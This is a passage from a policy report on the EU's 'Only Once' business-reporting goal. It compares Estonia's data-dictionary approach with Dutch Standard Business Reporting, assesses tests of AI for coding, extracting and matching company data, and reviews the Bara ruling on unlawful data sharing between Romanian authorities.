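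The Estonian Chamber of Commerce and Industry's *Administrative Burden in the Field of Statistics* reports that companies had suggested the statistics office use their payroll tax declarations to find the hourly pay of men and women. The office replied that it would gladly do so, but the registers did not contain working hours. For a wage survey, it could have used more register data if employers had provided their employees' personal codes, but they were unwilling to and so had more questions to answer.

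Companies have nevertheless saved time on statistics. They spent 167,731 hours on the office's questionnaires in 2025, 40% less than the 280,566 in 2023, according to Statistics Estonia's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). The office calculates these totals from rough estimates entered at the end of each questionnaire by the people who filled it in.

More than half of the saving, about 60,000 hours, came from one form about goods arriving from other EU countries, which the office stopped requiring from companies in 2025. Total hours fell by 59,256 that year, so the other changes roughly cancelled each other out, perhaps because two surveys that do not run every year were due. The office says it now uses tax board data for foreign trade statistics, so at least part of this saving probably came from reusing data. Companies rated their satisfaction with the questionnaires at 3.3 out of 5 in 2024 and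 3.28 in 2025.

### A dictionary of raw data

In 2021 Estonian officials completed a roadmap for moving all agencies to a common data dictionary, according to slides by Statistics Estonia (2022). A steering group from several agencies oversees the work together with the private sector, according to the state business agency EIS (2023).

A dictionary entry for "hours worked", for example, has to specify whether paid leave counts, which period the figure covers and whether it is given in hours or as a share of a full-time post. Each entry also needs a code that software can recognise, and often a rule that links it to other entries, such as a requirement that parts add up to a total.

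To agree on a dictionary entry, authorities have to compare what each of them asks for and why. One may accept another's version, or they may find more basic data from which each can calculate its own figure. If neither works, the dictionary needs two entries and the company has to supply both.

Estonia prefers to collect the more basic data, an idea the 2022 slides summarise as "No reports, only data". A company's software sends individual transactions, or one record per employee, and the authorities calculate the totals. The government expected this to reduce 3,000 fields in 70 reports to 81 fields, which is possible only if most of the original fields were repeats or different totals of the same facts.

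The first dictionary covers wages and labour. A company can answer four statistical questionnaires with one payroll file. The file includes each employee's occupation, place of work and share of a full-time post, so authorities could use it to calculate most of the metal-parts manufacturer's headcounts. But the company hands over more data this way, because it has to record these details for every employee and send the file monthly, even for annual questionnaires.

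Dictionaries for other fields are following one at a time. By the end of 2025, the dictionary for hotels and other accommodation was complete, and the one for business transactions was partly finished.

The business register also accepts raw data for annual accounts. Very small companies can transfer their bookkeeping from accounting software, and the register's system drafts the accounts for the owner to check and approve, according to *New data bridge simplifies the submission of annual reports* by RIK, the state centre that runs the register. Five accounting programs took part at the start. RIK wants this "data bridge" to supply the tax board, the register and the statistics office at the same time, its project leader said in *Riigile andmete esitamine muutub lihtsamaks*, an interview with the accountants' news site Raamatupidaja. The planned system would be closer to "Only Once" than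 anything the EU has built.

### The accountants' strike

Estonian officials had wanted most companies to report automatically by 2025. The first big step came in October 2026, when companies could start sending payroll data to the tax board directly from their accounting software, according to Raamatupidaja's *Maksuameti juht andmepõhisest aruandlusest* (2026). From April 2027 companies will send VAT data the same way, and the board will calculate the tax, as Деловые ведомости's *Вместо декларации* (2026) reports.

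Estonian accountants called a warning strike for 10 and 11 November against the new payroll declaration, which more than 89,000 employers have to file. They complained that filing had become unreasonably complicated, that some of the technical systems did not work and that nobody had involved accountants in the design (Tähismaa, 2026, *Eesti raamatupidajad planeerivad rahvusvahelisel raamatupidajate päeval hoiatusstreiki*). They also objected that the state was collecting data it did not need for tax.

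Tiina Timmotalo, who runs an accounting firm, wrote in *Поданная декларация еще не означает, что новая налоговая система работает исправно* (2026) that the new system had added work instead of saving time. She also wrote that the number of declarations filed does not reflect the effort behind them. Other accountants opposed the strike because they feared their clients would suffer, according to Деловые ведомости's *Протестуют против государства, а страдают клиенты* (2026).

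The complaint about unnecessary data probably follows from the design, because a payroll file that several authorities can use has to contain details that the tax board alone would not need. All employers have to provide these details, but only some will be spared a statistical form in return. If Statistics Estonia sends questionnaires to 25,000 companies, at least 64,000 of the 89,000 employers do not receive one.

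The system may still succeed after a difficult first month. Laivi Laidroo, an associate professor at TalTech in Tallinn, accepts that the change may not make work easier at once. But Laidroo argues in Raamatupidaja's *Kas masin-masin aruandlus teeb ettevõtja elu päriselt lihtsamaks* (2026) that earlier experience with very small Estonian companies suggests well-planned simplification can help them meet their reporting obligations.

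### How Estonia calculates its savings

The Estonian Tax and Customs Board expects automatic reporting to save businesses at least 4 million working hours, according to its *Data-based reporting*. According to Raamatupidaja's *Ettevõtjate elu läheb lihtsamaks*, the board based this estimate on use of its online portal, where taxpayers spend nearly 5 million active hours a year. The board therefore seems to assume that automatic reporting will save about four fifths of this time.

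The saving is a forecast, unlike the portal hours, which were measured. Accountants who no longer log in to the portal may instead spend the time checking and correcting data in their own software, where the board cannot count it. Judged by portal hours, the October change could look like a success even if accountants worked longer than before. The 5 million hours may also include time spent by private individuals, who would save no time from new accounting software.

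The government has also estimated that businesses will save €132 million over five years on annual accounts, VAT and payroll declarations, or €26.4 million a year. If the tax board's forecast of 4 million hours saved is also yearly, each hour would be worth €6.60, far less than an hour of an accountant's time. The two estimates may cover different reports or assume a different pace, but officials would have to explain the gap before anyone could rely on either. Companies reported spending about 113,000 fewer hours on statistics in 2025 than in 2023, less than 3% of the tax board's forecast.

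### How Standard Business Reporting works

The Dutch reform behind Standard Business Reporting (SBR) started in 2003, according to the SBR programme. In June 2006, three ministers signed an agreement with accountants, tax advisers and software companies to use a new data dictionary, the Netherlands Taxonomy. Companies would take figures from their accounting software and send them through Digipoort, the government's electronic post office.

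The reports use XBRL (eXtensible Business Reporting Language), a format that attaches a dictionary label to each figure. An authority's computer can then identify 60,000,000 as a company's turnover for 2025 in euros, wherever the number appears in the file.

Suppose a large Dutch manufacturer sells goods for €48 million at home and €12 million to businesses in Germany. Its bookkeeper keeps the two amounts in separate accounts, under codes the firm chose itself. A national reference list links such accounts to the dictionary, so the software can add them up and label the result as turnover. In simplified form, the company's reports need these figures:

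| Report | Recipient | Figure needed |
|---|---|---|
| Annual accounts | Chamber of Commerce | Turnover: €60 million |
| Corporate income tax return | Tax Administration | Turnover: €60 million |
| Business survey | Statistics Netherlands | Turnover: €60 million |
| Credit report | Bank | Turnover: €60 million |
| VAT returns | Tax Administration | Sales in each period, by VAT rate |
| Return on trade within the EU | Tax Administration | Sales to German businesses: €12 million |

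The first four reports can use the same dictionary entry. The VAT return needs other entries because VAT law has different rules for what to count. For example, if the manufacturer sells an old machine, the sale belongs in the VAT return but not in turnover.

Digipoort confirms that it has received a report, checks it and forwards it to the right authority, which accepts or rejects it. Many of the checks are simple formulas, such as a rule that field A plus field B must equal field C. Software companies can build the same formulas into their programs, so an accountant sees mistakes while entering the data. Before XBRL, one error could delay a message for months, according to XBRL International's *How the Dutch Tax and Customs Administration reduces the administrative burden* (2019).

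Under SBR, the company defines and calculates its turnover once but still sends the figure to four recipients. In Estonia, one authority can fetch a figure from another, but the figure may not match the definition that the first authority needs. "Only Once" would need both shared definitions, as in the Netherlands, and data exchange between authorities, as in Estonia.

### How the Dutch agree on definitions

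A council and steering committee of public and private members govern SBR, and working groups handle the details. The public side includes the Ministry of Economic Affairs, the Tax Administration, the Chamber of Commerce and the statistics office. Banks, accountants, tax advisers and software companies represent the private side.

All the authorities share one set of rules for building reports, and each can add rules for the content of its own reports. About ten people at the Tax Administration maintain its part of the dictionary. When a tax law changes, they revise the entries and publish a new version, which software companies load into their programs.

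Frans Hietbrink, an adviser at the Tax Administration, compares choosing a standard to buying screws. If three agencies each buy a different size, the maintenance engineers need three sets of drills and plugs. If all three buy size 5, an agency that needed only size 4 gets more than it wanted, but maintenance becomes cheaper. The comparison works well for technical formats but less well for definitions, as the metal-parts manufacturer's four headcounts show.

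If a company's annual report contains an item with no suitable entry in the dictionary, the company has to use a more flexible format that lets it arrange the report as it prefers, according to PwC's *Mandatory filing of annual reports in SBR*. The company can then report accurately, but other users may find the item harder to compare.

### From voluntary to compulsory use

Starting in 2007, companies could use the dictionary, but few did. XBRL International, which maintains the XBRL format, blames this on software and gateways that could not yet handle large volumes, and on poor management of the dictionary. The government improved all three and relaunched the programme as SBR, but companies still did not switch. Many could already file electronically through an older channel, so changing software would have brought costs and few immediate benefits.

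The Tax Administration then made SBR the only way to file returns from accounting software, starting with income tax and corporate tax returns for tax years from 2013. VAT returns followed in 2014. This did not require a new law, because an earlier ministerial order had already made digital filing compulsory for companies. Anyone without suitable software could still file through its website.

By 2017 tax advisers and other service providers were filing about 85% of corporate tax returns in XBRL. There were about 12,000 of these providers and 200 software companies. The Tax Administration therefore had to win over these two groups, who then changed how 600,000 companies filed.

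Compulsory use for annual accounts took longer. Large companies were exempt until the 2025 financial year, according to Langdale, Kinds and Janssens in *From the 2026 annual report, mandatory digital filing via (i)XBRL (SBR)*. Two months before the rule took effect in January 2026, the dictionary was 19 years old, but XBRL International's *Wake-up call in the Netherlands as mandatory SBR filing (almost) arrives* (2025) reports that many accounting firms still did not know what the rule required.

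### The €750 million forecast and the later evidence

The Dutch government originally wanted to cut companies' administrative burden by 25% by the end of 2007. XBRL US's *SBR Case Study* (2023) quotes an OECD warning that the target depended heavily on three measures, the largest of which, common reporting across government with XBRL, was supposed to save about €750 million. The warning proved justified, as the system was only starting in 2007 and hardly anyone used it until it became compulsory six years later.

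XBRL International's evaluation lists fewer rejected messages, less manual work on errors and clearer definitions. These are real benefits, but the evaluation does not give the hours or euros that companies saved. It relies on the Tax Administration's own account, and XBRL International has an interest in promoting the format. Even in this favourable evaluation, XBRL International acknowledges "room for improvement" in the costs and efficiency of reusing data between authorities.

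Message counts are the best measured result. The Tax Administration handled 20.8 million XBRL messages in 2017, but about 9.3 million of them were its own replies, such as copies of tax bills and answers to requests for more time. More recently the volume has approached 60 million, according to XBRL International's *Dutch SBR approaches 60 million XBRL submissions*. These counts show that the system works at scale, but they do not measure how long a company needs to prepare a return, or whether it would have taken longer with the older electronic channel.

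### What the EU could copy

A law against duplicate databases would be the easiest part to write, but Estonia's experience suggests that it would achieve little without common definitions, since companies were still sending the same data more than once 16 years after the ban took effect. The approval procedure for new databases may be more useful. The EU could require a similar check for every new reporting obligation in EU law, and national governments could do the same for their own.

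The exchange layer is also feasible. Twenty member states already had a national data network when the Commission estimated the cost of the Once-Only Technical System (OOTS). Not every country needs X-Road, because most company data would move between authorities in the same country.

Agreeing on definitions is much harder. SBR involves five government bodies two decades after it began, according to XBRL US's *Standard Business Reporting* (2025). An EU system with five bodies from each of the 27 member states would involve 135, applying different tax and social insurance laws. A single EU dictionary for all company reports is therefore unrealistic within a few years.

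The EU could start with figures that EU law already regulates, such as those in company accounts, VAT returns and many statistical surveys. For other reports, each country could keep its own dictionary and link the entries to a common EU list where they match. This would take 27 sets of links, compared with 351 if every national dictionary were linked directly to every other one.

Even with a common list, the EU would have to choose between the two countries' methods. Dutch companies do the calculations themselves and send the finished figures, so they don't have to hand over their detailed records. Estonian companies increasingly send raw data, which leaves the calculations to the authorities but also gives the authorities records about individual employees and transactions. If an EU system accepted only one method, at least one of the two countries would have to rebuild its existing system.

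The Dutch Tax Administration has already accepted a foreign standard once, when the OECD chose a format other than XBRL for multinational companies' country-by-country tax reports. It did not insist on XBRL because these companies were building one tool for many countries. National authorities could accept an EU format for the same reason, but adopting it would be easier before they had built their own.

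Compulsory use made the biggest difference in the Netherlands, and the EU could require it by regulation in fields where it has the power, but the timing would matter. The Dutch made SBR compulsory after years of testing and left the tax office's website open to small firms. The Estonian strike shows the risk of making accountants use a new procedure before they think it works. A single EU deadline would be risky because some countries have far fewer companies with suitable software than others.

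In both Estonia and the Netherlands, national bodies collect most of the reports, which probably matters more than population size. Estonia has over 1,200 public databases even with only about 1.4 million people, and the Netherlands had more than 16 million people when it introduced SBR. In Germany, where OOTS has to connect thousands of local offices, the government would have to persuade many more authorities to accept the same entry.

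X-Road and SBR use labels, signatures and fixed formulas, and neither needs AI to move or check a report. The 40% fall in hours spent on Estonian statistics came mainly from a form that Statistics Estonia dropped. The office does use machine learning to sort purchases into categories, but for a household survey. It also lists AI among its ways of reducing questionnaires, without explaining how. The slowest work in both countries has been comparing definitions and agreeing on them, and AI could help with the comparing.

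## What AI can do with reported business data

AI might do three jobs for "Only Once". It could compare definitions, assign official codes such as the one for a company's industry, and find and label figures in reports. Von der Leyen did not name a technique, but statistics offices, a central bank and university researchers have tested software on these jobs or very similar ones.

### Giving each company an industry code

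Tax offices, social insurance funds and statistics offices want to know what industry a company is in. EU countries use a classification of economic activities called NACE, which each country can divide further. The Spanish version has 664 categories. Companies usually describe their business in a few words, and somebody has to turn the description into a code.

Spain's statistics office has built a tool for this called CodIA. Barragán, Pérez-Bote and colleagues (2025), in *Streamlining business functions in official statistical production with Machine Learning*, explain how it works:

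1. The staff collected about 420,000 descriptions with their codes, mostly from business surveys.
2. They added the official notes on each category and had language models write further examples, which brought the total to 2.5 million.
3. They trained a small program on these examples to learn which words go with which codes. This takes less than ten minutes on a laptop.
4. The program gives every code a score for each new description. It then either assigns the code with the highest score or shows a clerk all the codes above a chosen threshold.

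The tool chose the right code for 69% of about 1,000 descriptions that experts had checked. The experts had removed incomplete descriptions, so accuracy may be lower in everyday use. When the office added difficult questions that people had emailed to its classification experts, accuracy fell to 53%. An authority could not safely let such a program assign codes alone, but a short list of suggestions would save a clerk from searching 664 categories.

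France's statistics office, Insee, used language models for a related job. The EU had revised NACE, and Insee had 2.7 million descriptions with codes from the old version. An official table lists the new code or codes that can replace each old one. For 52% of the descriptions, about 1.4 million, the table offers more than one, so Insee had to choose:

1. Software retrieves the company's description and its old code.
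2. It looks up the possible new codes in the table, usually two to five.
3. It gives a language model the description, these codes and the official notes on what each code includes.
4. The model picks a code from the list or reports that the description is too vague.
5. Insee repeats this with a second model and with a slower "thinking" version of the first, and takes the majority answer.

About 25 experts had coded roughly 30,000 of the difficult descriptions by hand. The models' majority answer matched the experts' codes in 78% of cases, compared with about 75% for each model alone.

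The experts' answers were an uncertain benchmark for the models, though. When three experts coded the same descriptions without seeing each other's answers, all three agreed only 62% of the time. If each expert independently gave the standard answer 85% of the time, all three would agree on it about 61% of the time. By this rough calculation, the models were not far behind a single expert.

Insee then used the new labels to retrain the program that codes companies every day. The program is now about 80% accurate, as its predecessor was with the old codes, according to SSPHub's *Recoding NACE 2.0 to NACE 2.1 with LLMs* (2026), a project page from a French data science network for official statistics.

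The Nordic countries relied less on AI for the same revision. Denmark mainly used fixed rules and a dictionary of keywords. Sweden let companies choose their new code online and combined rules, language models and expert coding for the rest. Finland tested a language model and a more traditional program, and each was about 72% accurate. In Nielsen, Møller and colleagues' *Nordic Approaches to AI-Supported Economic Activity Classification after NACE Rev. 2.1*, staff from the three offices conclude that AI should supplement rather than replace controlled procedures.

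A wrong industry code does more harm at some agencies than at others. In a statistical total, mistakes in opposite directions partly cancel out. But Spain's tax agency and social security ministry also use these codes, and an accurate national total doesn't help a furniture shop that one of them treats as a roofer.

### Finding and labelling figures in reports

AI might also save companies work by extracting the figures one authority needs from a document they have already sent to another. Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, has a similar task. Banks that borrow from it must pledge securities as collateral, and the Bundesbank has to check each security's prospectus, which can be hundreds of pages long, to see whether the security qualifies.

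Hamotskyi, Gautam and Hänig (2026), in *LLM-Based Examination of Eligibility Criteria from Securities Prospectuses*, tested language models on this task with a collection of 413 German prospectuses, of which they set 145 aside for testing. About a third of the collection was also in English. Their system works as follows:

1. Ordinary software converts the PDF into text.
2. A language model finds each relevant item, such as the currency or the amount to be repaid, and copies the passage it comes from.
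3. The model rewrites the item in a standard form, so that "10.000,00€" becomes "EUR 10.000".
4. The model judges whether the item meets the bank's criterion.
5. A program with fixed rules combines these judgements with data the bank already has. It accepts the security only if all six criteria are met.

The better of two models led to the right decision for 84% of the documents, compared with 60% for an older system. Of the securities it accepted, 91% qualified, but it rejected 18% of all qualifying securities. An official can check an answer against the copied passages without reading the whole prospectus.

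The real task is harder than the one tested, because the researchers simplified the criteria and gave the system human-written notes on the general terms that some issuers reuse. But both models came out in 2024, and current ones would probably do better.

Listed companies in the EU already have to label figures in their annual reports in a format that software can read. A newer study, *Recognition Is Not Grounding* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026), removed these labels and tested whether language models could work out what the figures meant. It used reports for 2025 from 90 companies, 30 each in English, French and Greek.

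In one task, the researchers marked several figures and asked which of four accounting concepts the figures expressed. Eight of the models were right 97.3% to 99.4% of the time. In another task, they named a concept, such as revenue, and asked for every matching figure in the same excerpts. On average, about 8 of 41 figures matched. When a model had recognised the concept correctly, it still missed at least one matching figure in 26.6% to 41.9% of cases, depending on the model.

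In a typical omission, a model would report this year's revenue but not last year's, which appears in the next column. An official may not notice, because every figure the model did return is correct. Most of these models also found the fewest figures in Greek, so a system that works well on French reports might need separate testing on Greek ones.

Two financial experts checked a tenth of the test material and corrected about 2% of the labels for the second task, too few to explain the figures the models missed. But the researchers mostly used small, fast models and switched off step-by-step reasoning in the commercial ones, so the best models of late 2026 would probably miss fewer.

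Labelling is much harder with a long list of concepts. *FinTagging* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) tested models on all 17,688 concepts in the American accounting dictionary. Software first narrowed the list to the 200 most similar concepts, and a language model then picked one. The best model was right 19% of the time, partly because the correct concept was missing from the 200 in about two thirds of cases. Those models are old, but the result helps explain why Insee gives its models only a handful of codes.

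Authorities can sometimes take data from what companies already publish instead of asking them for it. In *Project Gaia*, the Bank for International Settlements, the Bundesbank and the European Central Bank built a prototype that extracts climate figures from public company reports. This would help less with small firms, which rarely publish such reports.

### Matching fields that mean different things

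The metal-parts manufacturer has four correct headcounts because four authorities define the number differently. AI could help find out which of these figures authorities can calculate from one another. A careful system would probably work like this:

1. Software collects the name, definition, unit and reference date of each authority's field.
2. A language model compares them and sorts each pair into "same", "convertible" or "not comparable".
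3. For a convertible pair, the model drafts a rule. To get the statistics office's 54, for example, the rule would add up each employee's share of a full-time post.
4. Officials test the rule on companies for which they have both figures, and approve or correct it.
5. Ordinary software applies the approved rule to every company.

The language model would then run once for each pair of fields instead of once for every company. Officials could read the resulting rule, and companies could challenge it. If the model converted each company's figures directly, it might treat two identical firms differently, and nobody could explain why.

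Published tests on two authorities' company databases are hard to find. The closest evidence is Insee's recoding, since the old and new versions of NACE divide industries differently. Insee also tried recoding without the official table that links old codes to new ones. Software searched all 732 new French codes for the five most likely, and the language model chose from those. The table below compares the two methods, both using the same model.

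| | With the official table | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct code is on the short list | 90.0% | 83.5% |
| Model picks it when it is there | 83.4% | 78.1% |
| Correct overall | 75.3% | 65.3% |

The table that officials had drawn up therefore added ten percentage points. However, in about 10% of cases the company's old code was wrong, so the table did not give the model the correct new code.

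Qian and colleagues included a task that comes even closer to comparing definitions. They showed models four excerpts from different companies' reports, three with figures for one accounting concept and one with figures for a similar concept. The models had to find the odd one out without seeing any labels. Their accuracy ranged from 35.6%, not much better than guessing, to 95.1%. Because models vary so much, an authority would have to test the exact model it planned to use.

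Models' ratings of their own confidence are a poor guide to which answers officials should check. When Insee prompted its models for such ratings, the ratings were too high overall and often as high for wrong answers as for right ones. *Automated Analysis of Sustainability Reports* (Schmoll and Jatowt, 2025) also found models' confidence scores unreliable.

Spain's statistics office had more success with a separate program that learns from past corrections which forms are likely to be wrong. In a health survey, about 75% of the forms with an error in the variable being checked were in the half that the program ranked as riskiest. Reviewing only that half would save time but miss about a quarter of the faulty forms.

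### How small error rates add up

An error rate of 1% sounds low, but a report can have many fields. If p is the chance that a field is wrong and n is the number of fields, and if errors are independent of one another, the chance that a report contains at least one error is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 100 fields and an error rate of 1%, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Checking the fields reduces the share of faulty reports, but only very thorough checks bring it close to zero:

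| Errors that checks catch | Errors left per field | Reports with at least one error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 63% |
| Three in four | 0.25% | 22% |
| Nine in ten | 0.1% | 10% |
| Ninety-nine in a hundred | 0.01% | 1% |

If 100,000 companies each filed such a report every month, checks that caught 90% of errors would still leave almost 10,000 faulty reports a month.

The Bundesbank test shows the same effect with only six criteria. A system that was right 97% of the time on each criterion would get about 83% of documents right if errors were independent and every error changed the result. This is close to the 84% that Hamotskyi and colleagues measured. Likewise, the omissions that Qian and colleagues found correspond to missing only about 4% to 7% of the individual figures.

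In practice, errors are often connected. Suppose a report has five tables with 20 fields each, and a model misreads one table in a hundred by shifting every value down a row. The average error rate per field is still 1%, but only about 5% of reports contain an error, and each of those has at least 20 wrong values. An official would probably notice 20 absurd values sooner than one wrong but plausible value.

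By the same arithmetic, a bookkeeper who mistypes one field in a hundred gets 63% of such reports wrong, and authorities accept these reports today. The important questions for "Only Once" are whether AI makes more mistakes than the people who now fill in the forms, and whether anyone finds those mistakes. An authority could measure this by having software and staff process the same few thousand reports and having experts check both sets of results.

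A misspelled street name may do no harm, but a misplaced decimal point in a company's profit could multiply its tax bill by ten. It would therefore make sense to check each high-stakes figure and only a sample of the rest. Fixed formulas like those in the Dutch system can check every report at almost no cost and catch some mistakes.

### One wrong value at five authorities

Suppose five authorities need to know a company's turnover, and each time someone enters the figure there is a 1% chance of a mistake. If the company files five times, the chance that at least one authority gets a wrong figure is about 5%. If it files once and the authorities share the figure, the chance is 1%, but any mistake reaches all five. In both cases, the authorities receive an average of 5 wrong figures for every 100 companies.

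An error is easier to spot when a business files separately with five authorities. If four have €6 million and the fifth has €60 million, anyone who compares the figures can see that something is wrong and guess which one to doubt. If the authorities instead share one filing that contains the error, all five records show €60 million, and their agreement can be mistaken for confirmation.

This advantage of separate filings is smaller in practice than in theory. Authorities often don't compare their records, and the law may not let them. Even when they do compare them, the figures can differ for good reasons, as the four headcounts do. An official who sees 60 and 54 cannot tell whether somebody made a mistake or counted full-time posts.

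Sharing also makes corrections easier if the system records where each value came from and who received it. The company could then correct its turnover figure once, and all five authorities would receive the correction. Without such a record, a company might fix the mistake at the tax office and find it again in a statistical survey a year later.

If AI converts a company's correctly reported turnover before another authority receives it, the company has no reason to suspect that the authority has a different number. A preview like the one in the Once-Only Technical System (OOTS) would help, but checking five sets of converted figures would give bookkeepers back some of the work that single reporting was meant to remove.

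### The employers' study and tools for companies

The employers' group of the European Economic and Social Committee (EESC) published a study on AI and red tape in 2025, more than a year before von der Leyen's speech. EESC's *A Business-Centric Approach to Cutting Red Tape* (2025), by the consultancy Sira Consulting and the software company Y.digital, describes a pilot version of a "Regulatory Burden Index". The tool reads laws and does not process any data about companies. It works in four steps:

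1. Software splits a law into short passages and compares their meaning with experts' definitions and examples of 14 kinds of duty, such as reports, permits and audits. It marks the passages that are similar enough.
2. A language model lists the duties in the marked passages, with how often they apply and to which businesses.
3. The software counts the duties and gives more weight to those that experts consider more burdensome. The result is a score for each law.
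4. Where the necessary data exist, it estimates the cost with the Commission's Standard Cost Model.

The developers ran the tool on more than 1,800 EU regulations and directives. In a published sample, it found 15 duties in a law on fluorinated greenhouse gases and 17 in one on plant pests. The law on gases still scored higher, at 10.6 compared with 7.6, because its duties were in more heavily weighted categories. The developers chose these weights only as an illustration, so different weights could change the ranking.

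Cost estimates are the weakest part because laws seldom state how many companies they affect, and an EU directive may let national law set how often companies must report. The developers told the language model not to guess such details, but it still sometimes put a reporting duty in the wrong category or invented a category. They want experts to review the output and add examples to improve it. The study does not appear to include an accuracy rate, so it is difficult to know how many duties the tool overlooks.

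The function most relevant to "Only Once" is an extra step in which the language model compares the lists of duties from several laws to find overlaps. This could reveal that two laws require the same figure. Legislators would still have to remove one of the requirements or let the authorities share the figure. The study mentions the once-only principle only briefly, as something that member states could apply.

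Stefano Mallia, the president of the employers' group, wants the EU to use the index from the start of the lawmaking process, not just to assess finished laws (*Opening speech by EESC Employers Group's President Stefano Mallia*). The index would then be most useful against new duplicates, which are easier to delete from a draft than from a law that an authority already depends on.

Other tools help companies find out what their legal duties are. Sandra Parthie, who heads the EESC's internal market section, argued in an article for Confrontations Europe (2026) that companies need a better overview of which duties in 365,000 pages of EU law apply to them. The Czech Chamber of Commerce already has a database that lists a company's duties by size and industry. It was built without AI, by a large team of lawyers who analysed the laws. Mallia and Zajíček also praise the Czech idea of attaching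 a simple table of duties to every new law, which would make such a database much cheaper to maintain.

Only some of these tools would reduce the number of reports:

| Tool | Who uses it | What it processes | What happens to reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database of duties | Companies | Laws | Companies file the same reports but spend less time finding out which ones |
| Software that drafts reports | Companies | The company's own records | Companies file the same reports with less work |
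| Regulatory Burden Index | Lawmakers | Laws | Lawmakers may find and remove duplicates |
| Coding, extraction and matching | Authorities | Companies' reports | Companies may file fewer reports if authorities share the results |

Companies can now buy the first two kinds of tool. Von der Leyen promised something closer to the last kind, which depends on authorities and the laws that govern them.

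### Whether AI can replace common definitions

AI's main appeal is that it could save authorities years of negotiation over shared definitions. After two decades, the Dutch data dictionary still covers only five public bodies. With AI, each authority could keep its own form and definitions, and software would translate between them. The environmental regulator would not have to give up a useful figure to match the tax office's.

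Language models can code companies from ordinary descriptions, and Finland's statistics office found that they need no earlier examples of correctly coded companies to do so. Insee, France's statistics office, used them to relabel about a million descriptions, which would have taken its experts years. When a definition changes, software can compare the descriptions with the new one overnight.

However, the models did better when people had defined more in advance. Insee's model gained ten percentage points from a table drawn up by officials, and the Bundesbank system uses fixed rules to make the final decision. Companies also know what their figures mean, so a label attached by their accounting software, as in Dutch Standard Business Reporting, is more reliable than one a model infers later. Spain has made its new industry classification compulsory in all administrative registers, so authorities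 can reuse each other's codes without converting them.

In June 2026, BusinessEurope (2026), a federation of national business associations, also called for "interoperable digital systems" that would let companies report data only once.

Fixed rules also make mistakes. When a Danish or Swedish company changes its industry code, the register automatically assigns it the code from the old classification that most often matches the new one. If 70% of companies with a given new code used to have old code A and 30% had old code B, the rule gives them all code A and is wrong for 30%. A language model that reads the company's description might do better, but everyone can see the fixed rule, and statisticians can allow for an error they know about.

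Testing AI also requires agreed definitions. Insee could measure its models' accuracy only because 25 experts had coded 30,000 descriptions, and even they often disagreed. If two authorities have never agreed whether a headcount includes agency workers, nobody can check whether the software has converted the figure correctly, and a confident answer from a model would only hide the disagreement.

Common definitions and fixed rules are better than AI for figures that companies already calculate in their accounting software. AI is more useful for free text, old documents and preparing a data dictionary. It could compare thousands of fields, suggest which ones are probably the same and draft the conversion rules, leaving officials to discuss the difficult cases. This might shorten the negotiations considerably, but officials would still have to decide whether the regulator can accept a headcount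 of 60 instead of 58.

AI can also help when an official makes the final decision. *Supervisory screening with large language models* (2026), a BIS bulletin, describes a tool that compares bank prospectuses with capital rules and ranks possible discrepancies for supervisors to examine. In tests on documents from Credit Suisse and India's Yes Bank, the tool found discrepancies that later mattered in disputes over who had to bear losses. Such a tool can be useful even if it is often wrong, because an official reads the flagged passage before anyone acts on it.

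### Missing data and permission to share

AI cannot recover a fact that nobody recorded. The metal-parts manufacturer's payroll does not include the six agency workers at its factory, so no model can find them there. Estonia's statistics office could not calculate hourly pay from tax declarations for the same reason.

A model can estimate a missing figure, but the estimate may be worthless. Schmoll and Jatowt collected annual reports from 190 companies, most of them German or Austrian. These companies must disclose what share of their turnover, investment and operating costs falls under the EU Taxonomy, a list of economic activities that the EU uses to define green investments. The researchers removed the section with these figures and asked two Google Gemini models to predict the figures from the rest of the report or from basic facts about the company.

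The predictions were no better than giving every company the average. The researchers measured this with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average. One result for turnover was −0.21, meaning the squared errors were 21% larger than if the model had always predicted the average. Newer models might predict more accurately, but they could not determine how a company had divided its turnover if the report didn't include that information.

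Estimates are more useful for statistics than for decisions about a single company. If a statistical office estimates missing headcounts for 10,000 factories, the total can be quite accurate as long as the overestimates and underestimates largely cancel out. But an inspector planning an evacuation needs the actual headcount at one factory. If the estimate is 52 and 58 people are inside, the plan leaves out six people, even if the model is accurate on average.

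AI cannot give authorities legal permission to share data either. Tax secrecy, statistical confidentiality or, for personal data, purpose limitation may forbid an authority to pass on what a company has reported. If the tax office may not give its payroll records to the statistics office, for example, a model that could convert them perfectly would not help. EU law places further duties on public bodies that use AI.

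Using AI may even create a new need for permission, because an authority that sends company reports to an outside provider's language model is giving them to another organisation. Barragán and colleagues list confidentiality concerns as a drawback of using general language models to assign codes, and their small program avoids this problem. Insee runs its language models on its own computers, which costs more than subscribing to a commercial service but keeps the data with the authority that collected them.

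## Three cases in which authorities' reuse of data was found unlawful

Courts have ruled against authorities in Romania, the Netherlands and Australia for reusing data about people. Romania's tax office gave income data to the health insurer, Dutch authorities linked their databases to look for fraud, and Australia used tax data to reclaim welfare benefits. The Romanian data came from self-employed people and the Australian data from employers, so businesses had reported the data in both cases. None of the three systems appears to have used modern AI.

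### Bara: income data sent to Romania's health insurer

Smaranda Bara and many other self-employed Romanians declared their income to the tax office. The tax office passed the figures to the National Health Insurance Fund, which used them to demand unpaid contributions. Neither authority had told the taxpayers about the transfer. They sued, and a Romanian appeal court asked the EU's highest court whether EU law allowed this.

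The Romanian government relied on a 2006 law that required public bodies to give the fund the data it needed to certify that someone was insured. The law left the details to a protocol, which the tax office and the fund signed in 2007 but never officially published. Under the protocol, the tax office sent the fund its database of incomes and updated it every three months.

The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Bara and Others* (2015) that EU law does not allow authorities to transfer and process personal data without informing the people concerned. Under the data protection directive of the time, Romania's tax office had to tell people which organisations would receive their data. The health insurance fund that received it had to tell them which kinds of data it was using and why. People who do not know about a transfer cannot ask to see the data, correct a mistake or object.

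Member states could make exceptions, including for tax matters, but only through legislation, and the protocol was not legislation. The 2006 law did not cover the transfer either, because the fund did not need income data to certify that someone was insured. People without taxable income could be insured too.

The court did not require the authorities to ask for consent. According to Kordys, in *No permission needed for public institutions to share personal data*, Pedro Cruz Villalón, the advocate general who advised the court, had argued that they did not need it if the transfer was necessary for a public task. He also thought that the fund might need income data to establish who was insured, but on that point the court followed the Romanian judges' reading of their own law. The court left those judges to decide what the ruling meant for the contributions the fund had demanded.

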